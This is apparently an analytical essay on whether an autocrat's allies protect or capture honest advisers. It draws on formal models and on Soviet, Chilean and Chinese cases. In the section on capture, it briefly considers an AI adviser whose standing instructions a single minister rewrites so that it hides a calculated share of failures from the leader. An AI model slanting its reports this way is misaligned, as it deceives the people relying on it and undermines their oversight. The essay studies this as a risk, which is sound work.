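A ruler with 100 captains would have nothing left for himself. If every contender chooses the size of force that suits him best before the battle, each recruits about 83 captains and promises them 83% of the revenue. A ruler who offered only a weak court could not recruit any captains against such rivals, because a weak court fails once rivals have more than about 45. Myerson's main result is that a contender accepts a body that can depose him because nobody would fight for him otherwise.

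Moving from separate dealings to a weak court adds only about seven captains, while moving from a weak court to a strong one adds more than 40. So captains gain a little from hearing about each other's treatment and a great deal from being able to remove the ruler. In the model, the ruler wants to be bound before a battle, but once he has won and no challenger is in sight, he would rather pay fewer people. An adviser's safeguards are therefore easiest to obtain while a leader is still competing for support, and the leader has most reason to regret them afterward.

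### From cheated captains to silenced advisers

In Myerson's model, the court protects captains without needing an adviser, because a captain knows whether he has been paid. An adviser becomes useful when allies cannot tell whether they have received their share, as in Boix and Svolik's model. Myerson argues that the court can also enforce other duties on the leader, as long as courtiers would see a violation and lose all confidence in him because of it. A rule that nobody may alter the chief economist's report could work this way if allies reacted to a breach as they would to the leader cheating one of them.

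Whether the courtiers would protect an honest adviser depends on conventions that the model cannot predict. Myerson notes that the leader may be able to cheat people whom the courtiers regard as aliens without hurting his reputation among them. A career statistician who belongs to no faction could easily be such an alien, and an AI system even more easily. Myerson also suggests that a formal rule is likely to bind a leader who proclaimed his obedience to it throughout the time he was building his following, since breaking it would shock people whose trust developed around it. A rule on advisers that a leader adopts in his fifteenth year in power would therefore bind him much less than one he swore to while gathering support.

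The model also gives the leader's allies little reason to speak up for an adviser. Once the court loses confidence, the leader stops paying anyone and every captain's position is worth nothing. A captain in the example above, whose place is worth 2, would therefore never complain unless the leader had already cheated him. This keeps complaints truthful, but it also means that a minister who still has his post and income would keep quiet about a doctored report, because he would lose both by raising the alarm. On this reading, a silenced adviser needs someone at court who has already lost everything, or allies who have milder ways to object than Myerson's all-or-nothing distrust.

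### Can shared beliefs replace real power?

Boix and Svolik, who doubt that shared expectations decide rebellions, could object that a court can make a leader's allies aware that he has cheated them but cannot give them troops. In their model, a leader who controls half of all power may survive even if every ally deserts him. He could therefore stay in office even if his council met weekly, heard honest reports and agreed unanimously that he was a cheat.

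Myerson could reply that the captains in his model do have real power, because the ruler cannot win the next battle without them, and that shared beliefs only determine whether they use it together. Each captain wants to support the leader if the others will and desert him if they will, so either outcome can sustain itself. A regular meeting at which everyone learns of a betrayal can shift the captains from support to desertion.

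His more ambitious reply is that a ruler's power consists largely of shared beliefs, an idea he takes from David Hume and the economist Thomas Schelling. In his example, two peasants arrive at the same ripe field. If both claim the harvest, they fight and both lose. If one claims it and the other defers, the claimant gains and the other loses nothing. When everybody believes that the ruler decides such cases, the peasant the ruler names claims the field because he expects the other to give way, and the other gives way because he expects the first to claim it. The ruler needs no soldiers on the spot, and he gets his revenue by selling these decisions. If a leader seems to hold half of all power, that power may really rest on the expectation that police chiefs and governors will obey him, which could vanish quickly.

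The second reply explains why regimes that looked solid sometimes collapse in a week, but it does not predict when they will. Most of the time, the same expectations help the leader by keeping his officials obedient. Myerson's formulas also partly support Boix and Svolik, because the captains' distrust does not hurt a ruler until someone comes to fight him. With a weak court and equal rivals, the largest share of revenue that a ruler can credibly promise is *a* / (2(0.1 + *a*)), where *a* is the expected number of challengers per year. That share is 40% when a challenger comes every two and a half years, but only 17% when one comes every 20 years.

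A well-known rule against silencing advisers could help allies who are strong enough to bring down a leader but unsure of one another. If a leader with ten allies would fall once six deserted, the rule might persuade six hesitant allies to move together. But if he could survive losing all ten, their beliefs about one another would make no difference.

### One report delivered in three ways

Suppose a leader has told each of his ten allies that their payments did not arrive because oil revenue fell this year. An economist finds that it rose and writes a report saying so. Whether the report helps the allies depends on how it reaches them.

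If the economist's report goes to the leader alone, he can suppress it without his allies ever knowing it existed, which leaves the economist without their protection. The economist may still be fairly safe, because the leader has much less reason to attack him over a finding that nobody else will see. Such a finding cannot embarrass the leader, who might even be glad to have the true figure.

If each ally receives a sealed copy, each learns that the leader has cheated him. He does not know whether the others received a copy, whether theirs contained the same figure, or whether the leader has quietly paid some of them off. Suppose that six allies are enough to bring the leader down and that everyone who has read the true figure would join in. An ally who thinks each of the other nine is 50% likely to have read it puts the chance of finding at least five more rebels at 50%. If he thinks each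 is only 30% likely, that chance drops to about 10%. With the earlier punishment of 2 for a failed rebellion, and no unpaid benefits to lose, he would need a challenger to offer at least 1 in the first case and about 1.8 in the second. He could ask the others what they received, but in a dictatorship asking is itself a step towards conspiracy.

If the economist reads the page aloud to the whole council, every ally knows the figure and knows that the others heard it. If they all expected one another to act, even a small offer would then be enough. They also know exactly which sentence to object to. But if nobody speaks, each ally learns that the others are not going to act, and the leader is safer than he was before the meeting.

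The leader will try to see the page before the meeting. Delivery to the whole council protects the economist's finding only if he sends it straight to the members on a date they all expect, so that they notice a delay or a gap in the agenda. Myerson makes a similar observation about courts, where courtiers can infer from another's unexplained absence that something is wrong. A leader who understands the difference between the three kinds of delivery will resist the council reading most, and in Paine's model of power-sharing he has good reason to.

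### The Soviet Union: Khrushchev and Lysenko

The Soviet agronomist Trofim Lysenko rejected genetics and promised large harvests from his own methods. In August 1948, with Stalin's support, the country's academy of agricultural sciences made his doctrine official, and geneticists lost their posts and laboratories. Nobody in Stalin's circle could object. Myerson counts Stalin among the exceptional tyrants who spread so much suspicion that their followers cannot unite against them. He thinks his model better fits the years after Stalin's death in 1953, when the party elite gained secure privileges.

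Those years are therefore a fair test. The Presidium, as the Politburo was then called, could threaten its leader. In June 1957 a majority of its members voted to remove Nikita Khrushchev, who survived only because the larger Central Committee overruled them. In October 1964 they tried again and succeeded. Lysenko, whom Khrushchev had backed for most of his time in office, lost the directorship of the Academy of Sciences' genetics institute within months. A commission inspected Lysenko's experimental farm and rejected the results he claimed for his cattle. Genetics returned to Soviet schools and laboratories.

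The inner circle's motives for removing Khrushchev do not fit a rescue of honest science, although the sequence of events looks like one. His colleagues charged him mainly with making decisions on his own, humiliating them and reorganizing the party and the farms on impulse, all of which harmed their own positions. Many scientists had petitioned the party leadership against Lysenko as early as 1955, and he lost the presidency of the agricultural academy the following year, yet Khrushchev was able to restore him to it in 1961. During the seven years between the two attempts to remove Khrushchev, his colleagues could have threatened him to protect the geneticists, who were aliens in Myerson's sense, but did not.

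The open resistance came from the Academy of Sciences. In June 1964 its members, voting by secret ballot, refused to elect one of Lysenko's associates, and Khrushchev threatened the Academy in response. The vote did not dislodge Lysenko, but it showed that a body with its own rules and elections could say no on one point without removing anyone from power.

Honest advisers were protected here as a by-product of Khrushchev's removal. Lysenko lost the patron he depended on, and the new leaders had no reason to keep defending a doctrine that had become identified with Khrushchev. The poor harvest of 1963, which forced the government to buy grain abroad, may have helped by making the failure of farm policy visible to every member of the leadership at once. That would fit the second premise of the argument, but it is hard to separate from any new leadership's wish to blame the old one. An honest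 adviser who depends on a single patron would likewise lose his position when the patron falls, however good his findings are.

### Chile: the junta and its Tribunal

In Chile, the dictator's allies did uphold findings that hurt their own side. Barros's *Constitutionalism and Dictatorship* argues that General Augusto Pinochet, who ruled from 1973 to 1990, was not the textbook personal dictator he is usually taken to be. The book draws on verbatim minutes, lent to Barros by a retired officer, of the military junta, which was made up of the commanders of the army, navy, air force and national police.

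The minutes and the junta's legislative files show that Pinochet gained the presidency in 1974 and 1975, when the junta settled its rules, but never gained control of legislation. The junta made laws by unanimous decision, so any commander could block one. Draft laws circulated among the commanders with legal analyses, each commander's amendments and notes on who disagreed, so all of them knew what the others had read. When Pinochet later tried to take over legislative power, the commanders of the navy and the air force stopped him. In Barros's account, the constitution of 1980 was the compromise that ended the quarrel. The commanders could hold out because each led a separate service, which is the kind of real power that Boix and Svolik require. That power had limits, and the air force's first commander in the junta, Gustavo Leigh, lost his seat in 1978 after a long conflict with Pinochet.

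The constitution created a Constitutional Tribunal of seven judges. Verdugo (2021) writes in *How Judges Can Challenge Dictators and Get Away with It* that the regime wanted the Tribunal to keep future elected congresses within the constitution, approve the junta's laws, settle legal disagreements inside the junta, and ban hostile political groups. The regime controlled every appointment. Judges served renewable eight-year terms, and the Tribunal published dissents, so the government could see how each judge had voted before deciding whether to reappoint him. Barros (2002) writes in *Even Custom Shoes Bind* that when the constitution came into force in March 1981, the opposition and foreign critics saw its democratic provisions as a façade.

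The constitution also provided for a plebiscite in 1988 on whether Pinochet would rule for another eight years. Only the Electoral Court could supervise the vote, but the junta's draft law would have set it up after the plebiscite, which the text of the constitution seemed to allow. In September 1985 the Tribunal ruled that the Electoral Court had to exist beforehand, because a plebiscite without it would not be legitimate. In 1986 it struck down twelve provisions of the law on voter registration and limited the electoral agency's power to cancel registrations. In 1987 it removed obstacles to founding and funding political parties. It then made the junta name an exact date for the plebiscite, which helped the opposition to organize. The junta complied each time, and Pinochet lost the plebiscite on October 5, 1988.

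Verdugo argues that the regime complied because defying the rulings would have hurt it more than obeying them. The rulings endangered Pinochet's hold on office, but defiance would have discredited the constitution, which the regime regarded as its main legacy and which reserved lasting powers for the military. It would also have divided his supporters, some of whom took the promised return to civilian rule seriously. By the time of the plebiscite, the air force commander, Fernando Matthei, was suggesting that Pinochet leave the army and run as a civilian, and the navy's commander, José Merino, preferred a civilian candidate. Some supporters had welcomed the 1985 ruling because they thought a supervised victory would count for more. Pinochet's behavior after the defeat fits this explanation. According to *Military Dictatorship and Constitutionalism in Chile* (Barros 2009), he appeared on television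 in uniform the next evening and insisted that the voters had rejected only a person and that the constitutional timetable still stood.

This reasoning is partly circular, because Verdugo infers from the junta's obedience that disobedience would have been worse for it. He has independent evidence of the divisions, however. He also compares Chile with Bolivia under Evo Morales and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez, where leaders with disciplined supporters were replacing the constitution anyway and the courts could not restrain them. Three countries are too few to settle the matter, and Verdugo himself doubts that the Chilean conditions will recur.

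Verdugo's other explanation is that Pinochet expected to win the plebiscite. Official polls predicted that he would, and he dismissed others as slanted, including opposition polls that by June 1988 put "No" ahead by 41% to 37%. He tolerated the Tribunal's unwelcome rulings partly because the official polls had misled him about their consequences. Verdugo thinks the regime would have been more inclined to defy the judges without this mistake, or without the split among Pinochet's supporters. This makes it harder to see the Tribunal's survival as a victory for honest advice.

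The commanders wanted rules that would protect them from Pinochet and a court that would serve the regime. They did not set out to help the opposition win a fair vote, so at the design stage any protection for the Tribunal was a by-product. Once the rulings came, the junta could have ignored them but chose to comply, even though this hurt its own side. That choice is closer to the report's definition of protection than anything in the Soviet case, though the junta acted for the sake of the constitution and its supporters' unity, and probably cared little for the judges' independence as such. Verdugo thinks Barros goes too far in speaking of constitutionalism here, but both attribute the restraint to disagreement among the several people who shared power.

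An adviser would have less to rely on than the Tribunal did. The constitution required the junta to submit these laws for review, the rulings were binding, and anyone could see whether the junta obeyed them. A leader can ignore a forecast without breaking any rule, and often without anybody noticing. The allies also upheld the Tribunal's findings but let the judge who wrote its 1985 decision go. Eugenio Valenzuela lost his seat when his term ran out, because the National Security Council, which Pinochet led, declined to renew it.

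Under the constitution, the Tribunal could strike down even laws that all the commanders had agreed on. Before the constitution came into force, the commanders could block one another, but Barros finds that nothing restrained them when they agreed, and that the courts could not protect individuals from the repression that followed the coup. Thousands of Chileans petitioned the courts against arbitrary detention, and judges often rejected their petitions.

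## Why the inner circle might take the adviser over

The Chilean commanders could tolerate their Tribunal partly because its judges ruled on elections and parties and never reported that a commander was stealing or running his service badly. An honest adviser would sooner or later report something of that kind. An autocrat's allies run the ministries, armies, provinces and state firms, so most of the country's failures happen under one of them. The leader can use such a report to dismiss an ally he already wanted to be rid of. Each ally would therefore like the adviser to report candidly on everyone but him.

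### What exposure costs an ally

How much an ally has to fear from exposure depends on what the leader can do to him afterward. In an example with invented numbers, honest advice is worth 3 to each ally, because the regime makes fewer mistakes and the leader finds it harder to cheat. An ally whose failures the adviser exposes loses 5 if the leader can dismiss him at will, but only 1 if dismissal needs the consent of a ruling council, since he then faces an unpleasant meeting and perhaps a smaller budget. If the allies agree to exempt one another from scrutiny, the advice is useless and each gets 0.

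An ally whom the leader can dismiss gets 3 − 5 = −2 from honest advice, so he prefers the agreement. An ally whom only the council can dismiss gets 3 − 1 = 2, so he prefers honesty. With these numbers, allies support an honest adviser only where they are already secure. Each ally would do best if the adviser spared him alone, which would give him the full 3, but an adviser who made that exception for every ally would report on none of them.

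Other numbers give other answers. Let *v* be the value of honest advice, *c* the cost of exposure, *q* the chance that the adviser exposes this particular ally, and *e* whatever the advice is still worth if it exempts everyone. The ally prefers honesty if

*v* − *qc* > *e*

The table gives his payoff from an honest adviser in the two kinds of regime, and his payoff if the adviser exempts everyone.

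| Assumptions | Honest adviser, leader can dismiss the ally | Honest adviser, council must consent | Adviser exempts everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chance of exposure is one half | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Chance is one half, and exempting everyone leaves advice worth 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Exposure is certain, and exempting everyone leaves advice worth 2.5 | −2 | 2 | 2.5 |
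| Exposure is certain, and a crisis doubles the value of honest advice | 1 | 5 | 0 |

With the original values of 3 for honest advice and 5 for the loss from exposure, even an ally whom the leader can dismiss prefers honesty as long as his chance of exposure is below 60%. A minister who runs a clean ministry, or believes he does, might therefore back an honest adviser even under quite a harsh leader. But an adviser who spares the allies may still report usefully on foreign armies or the weather. If such advice is worth 1.5, the limit falls to 30%. If it is worth 2.5, even secure allies who expect exposure would rather exempt one another. A crisis makes honest advice more valuable, but it also makes the leader look for people to blame. If the value of honest advice rises to 6 and the loss from exposure rises to 8, an insecure ally who is exposed still ends up at −2.

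Requiring the council's consent also protects members less reliably than a fixed cost of 1 suggests. Ministers may gladly vote out an unpopular colleague if they can divide his budget afterward, so the weakest members may fear exposure almost as much as they would under personal rule. If the council instead defends every exposed member, the adviser's findings have no consequences, and honest advice is probably worth less than 3 to everyone.

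The leader's own power matters too. An ally who could count on his colleagues when the leader controlled a third of all power may not be able to once the leader controls half. His loss from exposure then rises from 1 towards 5, which gives him a good reason to suppress the honest advice he used to defend. The adviser would therefore lose support on the council as its hold on the leader weakened.

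### Three forms of capture

Allies who want to shape an adviser's findings can do it alone, all together, or with the leader's help.

A single ally can take over the adviser if he controls the channel that carries its findings. With an AI adviser, he may be the only person able to rewrite its standing instructions, if no rule requires anyone else to approve the change. A model of propaganda in Egorov and Sonin's 2026 survey suggests that such an ally might do something subtler than have the adviser praise him constantly. The model describes an autocrat persuading citizens that he is strong, but here a minister is persuading the leader.

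Suppose the leader thinks there is a 40% chance that the minister's department is sound, and will keep the minister only if he puts the chance at 50% or more. If the adviser always reports the truth, the minister keeps his job 40% of the time. If the adviser always reports that the department is sound, the leader learns nothing and dismisses the minister. The minister does best with an adviser who always reports good news when the department is sound, and also reports it two times in three when the department is failing. The leader then hears good news 80% of the time. Half of it is true, which just meets his 50% threshold, so the minister keeps his job twice as often as he would with a fully honest adviser.

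The minister may also be able to overwrite the adviser's report at the last moment, without the leader seeing it. Let *p* be the probability that he manages this, and θ the leader's initial belief that the department is sound. The share of failures that the adviser himself should then hide is

β* = (θ / (1 − θ) − *p*) / (1 − *p*)

With θ at 0.4 and *p* at one half, the adviser should hide only a third of the failures, because the minister will overwrite many of the others. If *p* is above two-thirds, the leader ignores the reports. A minister who can tamper at will therefore gains nothing from the adviser, and might even want limits on his own control. The model assumes that the minister can commit in advance to a degree of slant, which Egorov and Sonin consider too strong an assumption in some circumstances.

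This makes capture harder to recognize. In the example, the adviser reports bad news about the minister in one case out of five, and the minister tolerates it because it makes the good news believable. An ally who accepts one unwelcome finding may still have captured the adviser. An observer would have to know how many failures went unreported to tell whether he had.

Allies can also capture an adviser together, by agreeing to exempt one another from scrutiny. Egorov and Sonin show, in another of their models, that members of an oligarchy may prefer to keep the income they have rather than challenge the system. Agreeing not to look into each other's affairs is an easy way to do that. In Soviet Uzbekistan, officials spent years reporting cotton that nobody had picked, and they bribed people in Moscow to accept the figures. Everyone along the chain gained, from farm managers who met their targets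 to ministry officials who could report a record harvest. Investigators began to pursue the case seriously in 1983, after Leonid Brezhnev had died and Yuri Andropov, the former head of the KGB, had replaced him. As the new leader, Andropov had an interest in exposing Brezhnev's friends.

Finally, the leader and one ally can combine against the others. The ally gets control of the investigations, and the leader gets evidence against anyone he wants to remove. Even true findings can serve this purpose, since a report on three selected ministers can ruin them while the other ministers do the same things without being investigated. Stalin's security chief Nikolai Yezhov went much further and invented cases against a large part of the Soviet elite in 1937 and 1938. Stalin had him arrested in 1939 and shot the next year, so helping the leader in this way does not give an ally much security.

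Reading the adviser's findings aloud to the whole council would make it harder for one ally to slant them or for the leader to use them selectively. It would not help if all the members had agreed to keep themselves out of the findings, because none of them would object to the omission.

### Publishing the truth to frighten allies

Secrecy protects allies' incomes as well as their posts. Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland (2018) point out in *Why Autocrats Disclose* that a closed regime can hide the money its members make from holding power and can keep citizens from organizing a revolt. Yet some autocrats publish a good deal of economic data. The same researchers' similarly titled paper, *Why do Autocrats Disclose?* (2018), argues that a leader may do this to keep his allies in line.

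Published figures help citizens protest together, just as a report read aloud helps a council act together. If the allies then overthrow the leader, the split signals that the regime is weak, and citizens may remove everyone in it, including the plotters. Allies who foresee this tolerate a leader they dislike. Publishing the figures is also risky for the leader, because citizens may revolt without a coup.

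In the model, the leader takes a share *k* of the regime's income, which is more than half, and his allies take the rest. If they remove him, they get his larger share. Staying together multiplies what each side receives by *r*, a measure of how far the two agree on policy, and removing the leader makes a successful revolt *w* times as likely. By publishing more, the leader raises the probability *P* that the citizens bring the regime down. The allies are just willing to keep him when

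(1 − *P*)(1 − *k*)*r* = (1 − *wP*)*k*

The left side is what they expect if they keep him, and the right side what they expect if they remove him. Solving for *P* gives the smallest risk of revolt that will deter them:

*P* = (*k* − (1 − *k*)*r*) / (*wk* − (1 − *k*)*r*)

If the leader takes 60% of the income, *r* is 1 and a coup doubles the chance of revolt, he has to publish enough to give the regime a 25% chance of falling. That is a large risk, but without it the allies would certainly remove him. If a coup would make revolt four times as likely, a 10% risk is enough. So in the model, leaders who have little to fear from their allies publish less.

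To test this, Hollyer and colleagues measured governments' openness between 1980 and 2010 by whether they reported 240 economic indicators collected by the World Bank. A one standard deviation increase in this index was associated with a 35 to 40% lower risk that a coup would remove the leader. In a leader's first year, the estimated risk was about 3.25% for a more secretive regime and 1.75% for a more open one. Leaders in their first five years disclosed somewhat more than longer-serving ones, and personalist regimes disclosed less than others.

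The estimates are imprecise. They rest on 36 or 37 coups, and the interval around the main one runs from a fall of 3% to a fall of 58%. When Hollyer and colleagues allowed the effect to vary with economic growth, the estimate barely changed, but its interval included zero in five of six specifications. They also warn against reading their results on types of regime as causal, since institutions both reflect and sustain the balance of power. They acknowledge that a competent leader may simply be good at both collecting statistics and preventing coups. Reporting figures to the World Bank is also quite different from letting an adviser publish that a war is failing.

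In this model, allies fear a crowd that does not distinguish between ministers, so even those with nothing personal to hide have a further reason to keep an adviser's findings inside the council. This fear also complicates the case for protecting an adviser by giving him a public audience. If published findings make allies afraid to remove the leader, they weaken the only threat that could stop him from silencing the adviser later. Boix and Svolik's argument leads to the opposite conclusion because it concerns what the allies themselves can see. Hollyer and colleagues note this difference and add that regimes probably circulate much information among their elites that the public never receives. Allies would do best with an adviser who reports fully to them and to nobody else.

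### Afghanistan, December 1979

Twice in 1979 the Soviet leadership discussed sending troops to Afghanistan, and it reached opposite decisions. Leonid Brezhnev was old and ill, and he shared power with colleagues who had held their posts for years and had little reason to fear dismissal. According to the illustration above, these men should have wanted honest advice.

In March, soldiers and townspeople in the city of Herat rose against the Afghan communist government, which asked Moscow for troops. The Politburo discussed the request over three days, and its minutes show that several members at first considered intervening. On the second day Andropov, then head of the KGB, argued that the Soviet Union could keep the Afghan government in power only by using its own troops and could not take that risk. The foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, agreed that the army would be fighting the Afghan people.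 Brezhnev joined the third session and supported refusing the request, and the premier, Alexei Kosygin, explained the decision to the Afghan leader, Nur Muhammad Taraki.

In September Taraki's deputy, Hafizullah Amin, overthrew him and then had him killed. Early in December Andropov wrote Brezhnev a private letter by hand, known from notes by Anatoly Dobrynin, the longtime Soviet ambassador in Washington. Andropov warned that Amin might be turning to the West, mentioned Amin's secret contacts with the American chargé d'affaires, and reported that Afghan communists in exile were ready to replace Amin and might need Soviet military help. He thought the Soviet units already in Kabul would be enough, with more troops near the border as a precaution. American diplomats did meet Amin that autumn, but their records show nothing like a defection.

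On December 8 Brezhnev discussed the matter with Andropov, Gromyko, the defense minister Dmitry Ustinov and the party secretary Mikhail Suslov. Two days later Ustinov told the chief of the General Staff, Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, to prepare a force of 75,000 to 80,000 men. The best account of Ogarkov's reaction comes from recollections that the Soviet general Alexander Lyakhovsky gathered afterward. Ogarkov objected that so small a force could not stabilize Afghanistan, and Ustinov asked whether he meant to teach the Politburo its business. At a meeting with Brezhnev and the others that day, Ogarkov argued for a political solution. He warned that Afghans had never tolerated foreign soldiers and that an invasion could turn the Islamic world against the Soviet Union. Andropov told him to keep to military matters. General Ivan Pavlovsky, the commander of Soviet ground forces, who had spent part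 of the autumn in Afghanistan, had also advised Ustinov against sending troops.

The formal decision of December 12 is a short page handwritten by Konstantin Chernenko and headed "On the situation in 'A'". It approves the proposals of Andropov, Ustinov and Gromyko, puts the same three men in charge of carrying them out, and mentions neither Afghanistan nor troops. Several Politburo members signed it, some days later. Kosygin did not attend, and his signature is missing. The troops crossed the border on December 25 and stayed for more than nine years, during which some 15,000 Soviet soldiers died.

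Three ministers who backed the same proposal had most of the contact with Brezhnev, and they controlled the agencies whose reports the others would have needed to challenge them. Ogarkov's minister dismissed his objections, and I know of no record that the full Politburo heard those objections before it approved the plan.

The case only partly fits the argument about capture. Brezhnev heard Ogarkov in person, so nobody had blocked Ogarkov's access to him. Brezhnev had received Taraki warmly in Moscow shortly before the coup and resented his murder, and the leadership feared that the United States, having lost Iran, would look for a foothold in neighbouring Afghanistan. It is unclear from the documents whether Andropov slanted his letter or believed all of it. Nobody punished Ogarkov, who kept his post until 1984. Still, the men outside the small group approved a one-page text without asking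 for the General Staff's opinion, even though their own positions were secure. Job security may lead allies to tolerate honest advice without leading them to seek it.

### Do rival allies correct one another?

One objection is that allies are rivals. If the defense minister doctors a report, the foreign minister and the intelligence chief have strong reasons to expose him, so no single ally should be able to control an adviser for long.

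The best evidence for this comes from the political scientist Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024), which compares how leaders organize the diplomats, soldiers and intelligence officers who advise them. According to a review article, *Uncertainty and Miscalculation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Mastro 2025), Jost distinguishes arrangements by how easily the leader can get information from the agencies and how easily the agencies can see one another's information. In integrated institutions, the agencies take part in the leader's deliberations and can check each other's claims. In siloed ones, each agency reports upward but cannot see what the others report. In fragmented ones, the leader keeps the agencies out of his decisions, so they have little reason to look for information he might need. A fourth type, which Jost calls dictatorial, is rare.

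Jost coded these arrangements for 152 countries from 1946 to 2015. States with integrated institutions were less likely to start international crises in which they failed to achieve their aims, and the type of institution predicted performance better than whether the state was a democracy. In *The Institutional Origins of Miscalculation in China's International Crises* (2023), Jost attributes part of the advantage to competition, because agencies that argue with one another give the leader better information. In his example from China, Mao still consulted his agencies widely in 1962, when he feared an invasion by the Nationalists on Taiwan, and the crisis passed without a serious misjudgment. By the 1969 border conflict with the Soviet Union, Mao had cut himself off from his agencies, and he miscalculated.

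Pakistan is an example of one ally controlling the information that reaches a leader, although its leader at the time was elected. In 1999 Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif approved an incursion into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir. The army proposed the operation and was also his main source of information about its prospects. According to Mastro's summary, he had no institution through which other officials could evaluate what the army told him.

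These findings qualify the research on insiders who hold dictators to account. A leader who fears his colleagues has a motive to avoid a disastrous war, but he can still start one if nobody warns him. Leaders can share power and still keep their advisers from correcting one another, as they did in China after Mao. No one ruled as Mao had, but the leaders distrusted the bureaucracy. Jost (2024) finds in *China after Mao* that they first kept the fragmented institutions they had inherited and then chose siloed ones. He links these institutions to misjudgments in the 1979 war with Vietnam and in the 2001 crisis, when an American reconnaissance plane collided with a Chinese fighter.

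Well-informed officials are more dangerous to a leader, so leaders tend to choose integrated institutions only when they do not feel threatened. By Jost's count, nearly two in five leaders since 1946 changed their institutions enough to move from one type to another. A leader who feels safe may consult widely and may also choose his crises more carefully, so some of the success that Jost attributes to institutions in his statistical analysis could come from the leader's safety. Mastro adds that Jost treats the information in his cases as clearer than it usually is. Officials can misjudge an adversary in good faith, and leaders often interpret accurate reports to fit what they already believe.

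The errors that Jost studies also differ from the ones an ally most wants to hide. A foreign ministry loses little by pointing out that the generals have misread Beijing or Delhi, but if it reports that they have been stealing, it can expect them to examine its own accounts in return.

Suppose a minister who exposes a rival makes a one-time gain of 6, perhaps from the rival's budget, but loses the rival's silence about his own failures, which is worth 1 a year. With a discount rate of 0.1, as in Myerson's example, that silence is worth 1/0.1, or 10, today, so he keeps quiet. If he also has a 10% chance each year of losing his post for unrelated reasons, the silence is worth only 1/(0.1 + 0.1), or 5, so he exposes the rival. Secure ministers can therefore stay silent about each other for a long time. Such a bargain would suit any leadership that settles its business by trading favors, as China's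 is often said to have done under Hu Jintao. Insecure ministers are more likely to break it, but they choose accusations that will do damage, so the leader gets a partial account of whoever is weakest.

Competition works best when the rivals disagree about a fact that none of them is to blame for, and it doesn't help when they agree. In 1973 Brezhnev made the heads of the KGB, the foreign ministry and the defense ministry full members of the Politburo, so in December 1979 any of the three agencies could have challenged the others there. Instead, their heads, Andropov, Gromyko and Ustinov, jointly proposed sending troops into Afghanistan.

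## Collective leadership in China after Mao and what it did for advisers

Unlike Brezhnev's ministers, who had little to fear from him, China's leaders had a great deal to fear from Mao. After he died in 1976, the survivors adopted rules meant to stop any successor from ruling as he had. They wanted to prevent abuses like the one at Lushan in 1959, when the rest of the leadership condemned a senior colleague for giving Mao accurate bad news.

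### Lushan, 1959

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to reorganize farming into huge communes and multiply industrial output within a few years. Local officials reported harvests that did not exist, the state collected grain based on those reports, and peasants began to starve. In July 1959 the party's leaders met at Lushan, a mountain resort in Jiangxi province. According to Teiwes and Sun's *Lushan Conference, July–August 1959*, Mao at first seemed prepared to change the policy significantly. Then the defense minister, Marshal Peng Dehuai, wrote him a private letter criticizing the Leap.

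Peng sat on the Politburo and had commanded China's forces in Korea, so he had far more influence than an ordinary adviser. He sent his criticism in a letter to Mao alone, which should have embarrassed Mao least, but Mao circulated it to the whole meeting. Hearing a finding together can help allies act against a leader, but here Mao had chosen the occasion, and everyone had to show the others whether he stood with Peng. Mao then attacked Peng in a speech and said that if the army sided with Peng, he would go to the countryside and raise another one.

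Three other officials fell with Peng. The Central Committee's resolution, in the text on the Marxists Internet Archive, told the party to smash the activities of their "anti-Party clique" and also to treat Peng with great sincerity and warmth. Li Rui, who was one of Mao's secretaries at the time, recalls in *No Dissent* that no one had the courage to defend the critics. Li lost his post after the meeting and went to work in the countryside.

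The party already had rules against this. In *The 18th Central Committee Leadership with Comrade Xi Jinping as General Secretary*, Miller traces them to 1948, when Mao himself complained about committees in which one person decided everything. The 1948 order did not apply to the Politburo, but the 1956 party constitution required every party organization to decide important issues collectively. At the congress that adopted it, Liu Shaoqi, Mao's second-in-command, said that a leader must never turn his back on a comrade who had disagreed with him from the right motives and through the normal procedure, but three years later Liu joined in condemning Peng.

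In January 1962, after the famine had killed tens of millions of people, about 7,000 officials met in Beijing to review the Leap. Liu's speech there included a passage on Peng that the party's official edition of his works leaves out. Schoenhals and Stone (1990), in *More Edited Records*, translated it from a booklet that Red Guards printed in 1967 to discredit Liu. In this version, Liu conceded that much of Peng's letter was factually correct and that a Politburo member did nothing wrong by writing to the chairman. He still called the struggle against Peng entirely correct because, he said, Peng had belonged to a secret clique and had foreign connections. Liu said that others who had made the same complaints about the steel drive and the communal mess halls had a right to, since they had no clique.

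Schoenhals and Stone find little support for either charge, and note that the earlier plot that Peng had supposedly led was aimed more at Liu than at Mao. In their reading, Liu wanted to keep Mao's support while rehabilitating other critics of the Leap. His distinction allowed the party to accept the findings and keep punishing Peng, who had reported them. It also meant that accuracy did not protect the author of a report, because the leadership could treat the same report as legitimate or treasonous depending on the motive it assigned to him.

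According to China Books Review (2026), the Beijing party leader Peng Zhen (no relation to Peng Dehuai) said at the same conference that members no longer dared to criticize and believed that a self-criticism would cost them their posts. Mao purged both Liu and Peng Zhen in the Cultural Revolution, which began in 1966. Peng Dehuai died in 1974, and the party cleared him only after Mao's death. In its 1981 resolution on its own history, the party called the 1959 verdict entirely wrong and said that the campaign against Peng Dehuai had cut short the correction of the Leap's errors, so the errors lasted longer (translation published by the USC US-China Institute).

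### Written rules and unwritten customs

Deng Xiaoping, whom Mao had purged twice, became China's most powerful leader at the end of the 1970s. Shirk (2018) writes in *China in Xi’s “New Era”* that Deng blamed the disasters of Mao's rule on a system that concentrated too much power in one person, not on Mao as an individual.

In February 1980 the Central Committee adopted a set of principles for political life inside the party. Party committees had to settle major policies and important appointments by discussion, and the minority had to accept the majority's decision. A committee's secretary was the equal of its other members. The principles prohibited birthday celebrations for leaders and monuments to living ones. They also came close to protecting advisers by barring the party from disciplining a member merely for saying or writing something mistaken.

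That August, Deng told the Politburo that a party secretary had only one vote, like everyone else. He said the purpose of the reform was to take full advantage of socialism and speed up modernization. That purpose is a stronger reason to listen to critics when they are useful than to defend them when they are not.

The party constitution of 1982 abolished Mao's old post of chairman and again required committees to decide major issues after democratic discussion. The six members of the Politburo Standing Committee each headed a different organization. Deng led the Central Military Commission, which commands the army; Zhao Ziyang led the government; and Chen Yun led the party's discipline inspectors. In January 1987 the general secretary, Hu Yaobang, lost his post, partly for using the party's Secretariat in ways that weakened the Standing Committee. The party then cut the Secretariat from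 ten members to four and required the Standing Committee to report regularly to the full Politburo, which began to meet about once a month.

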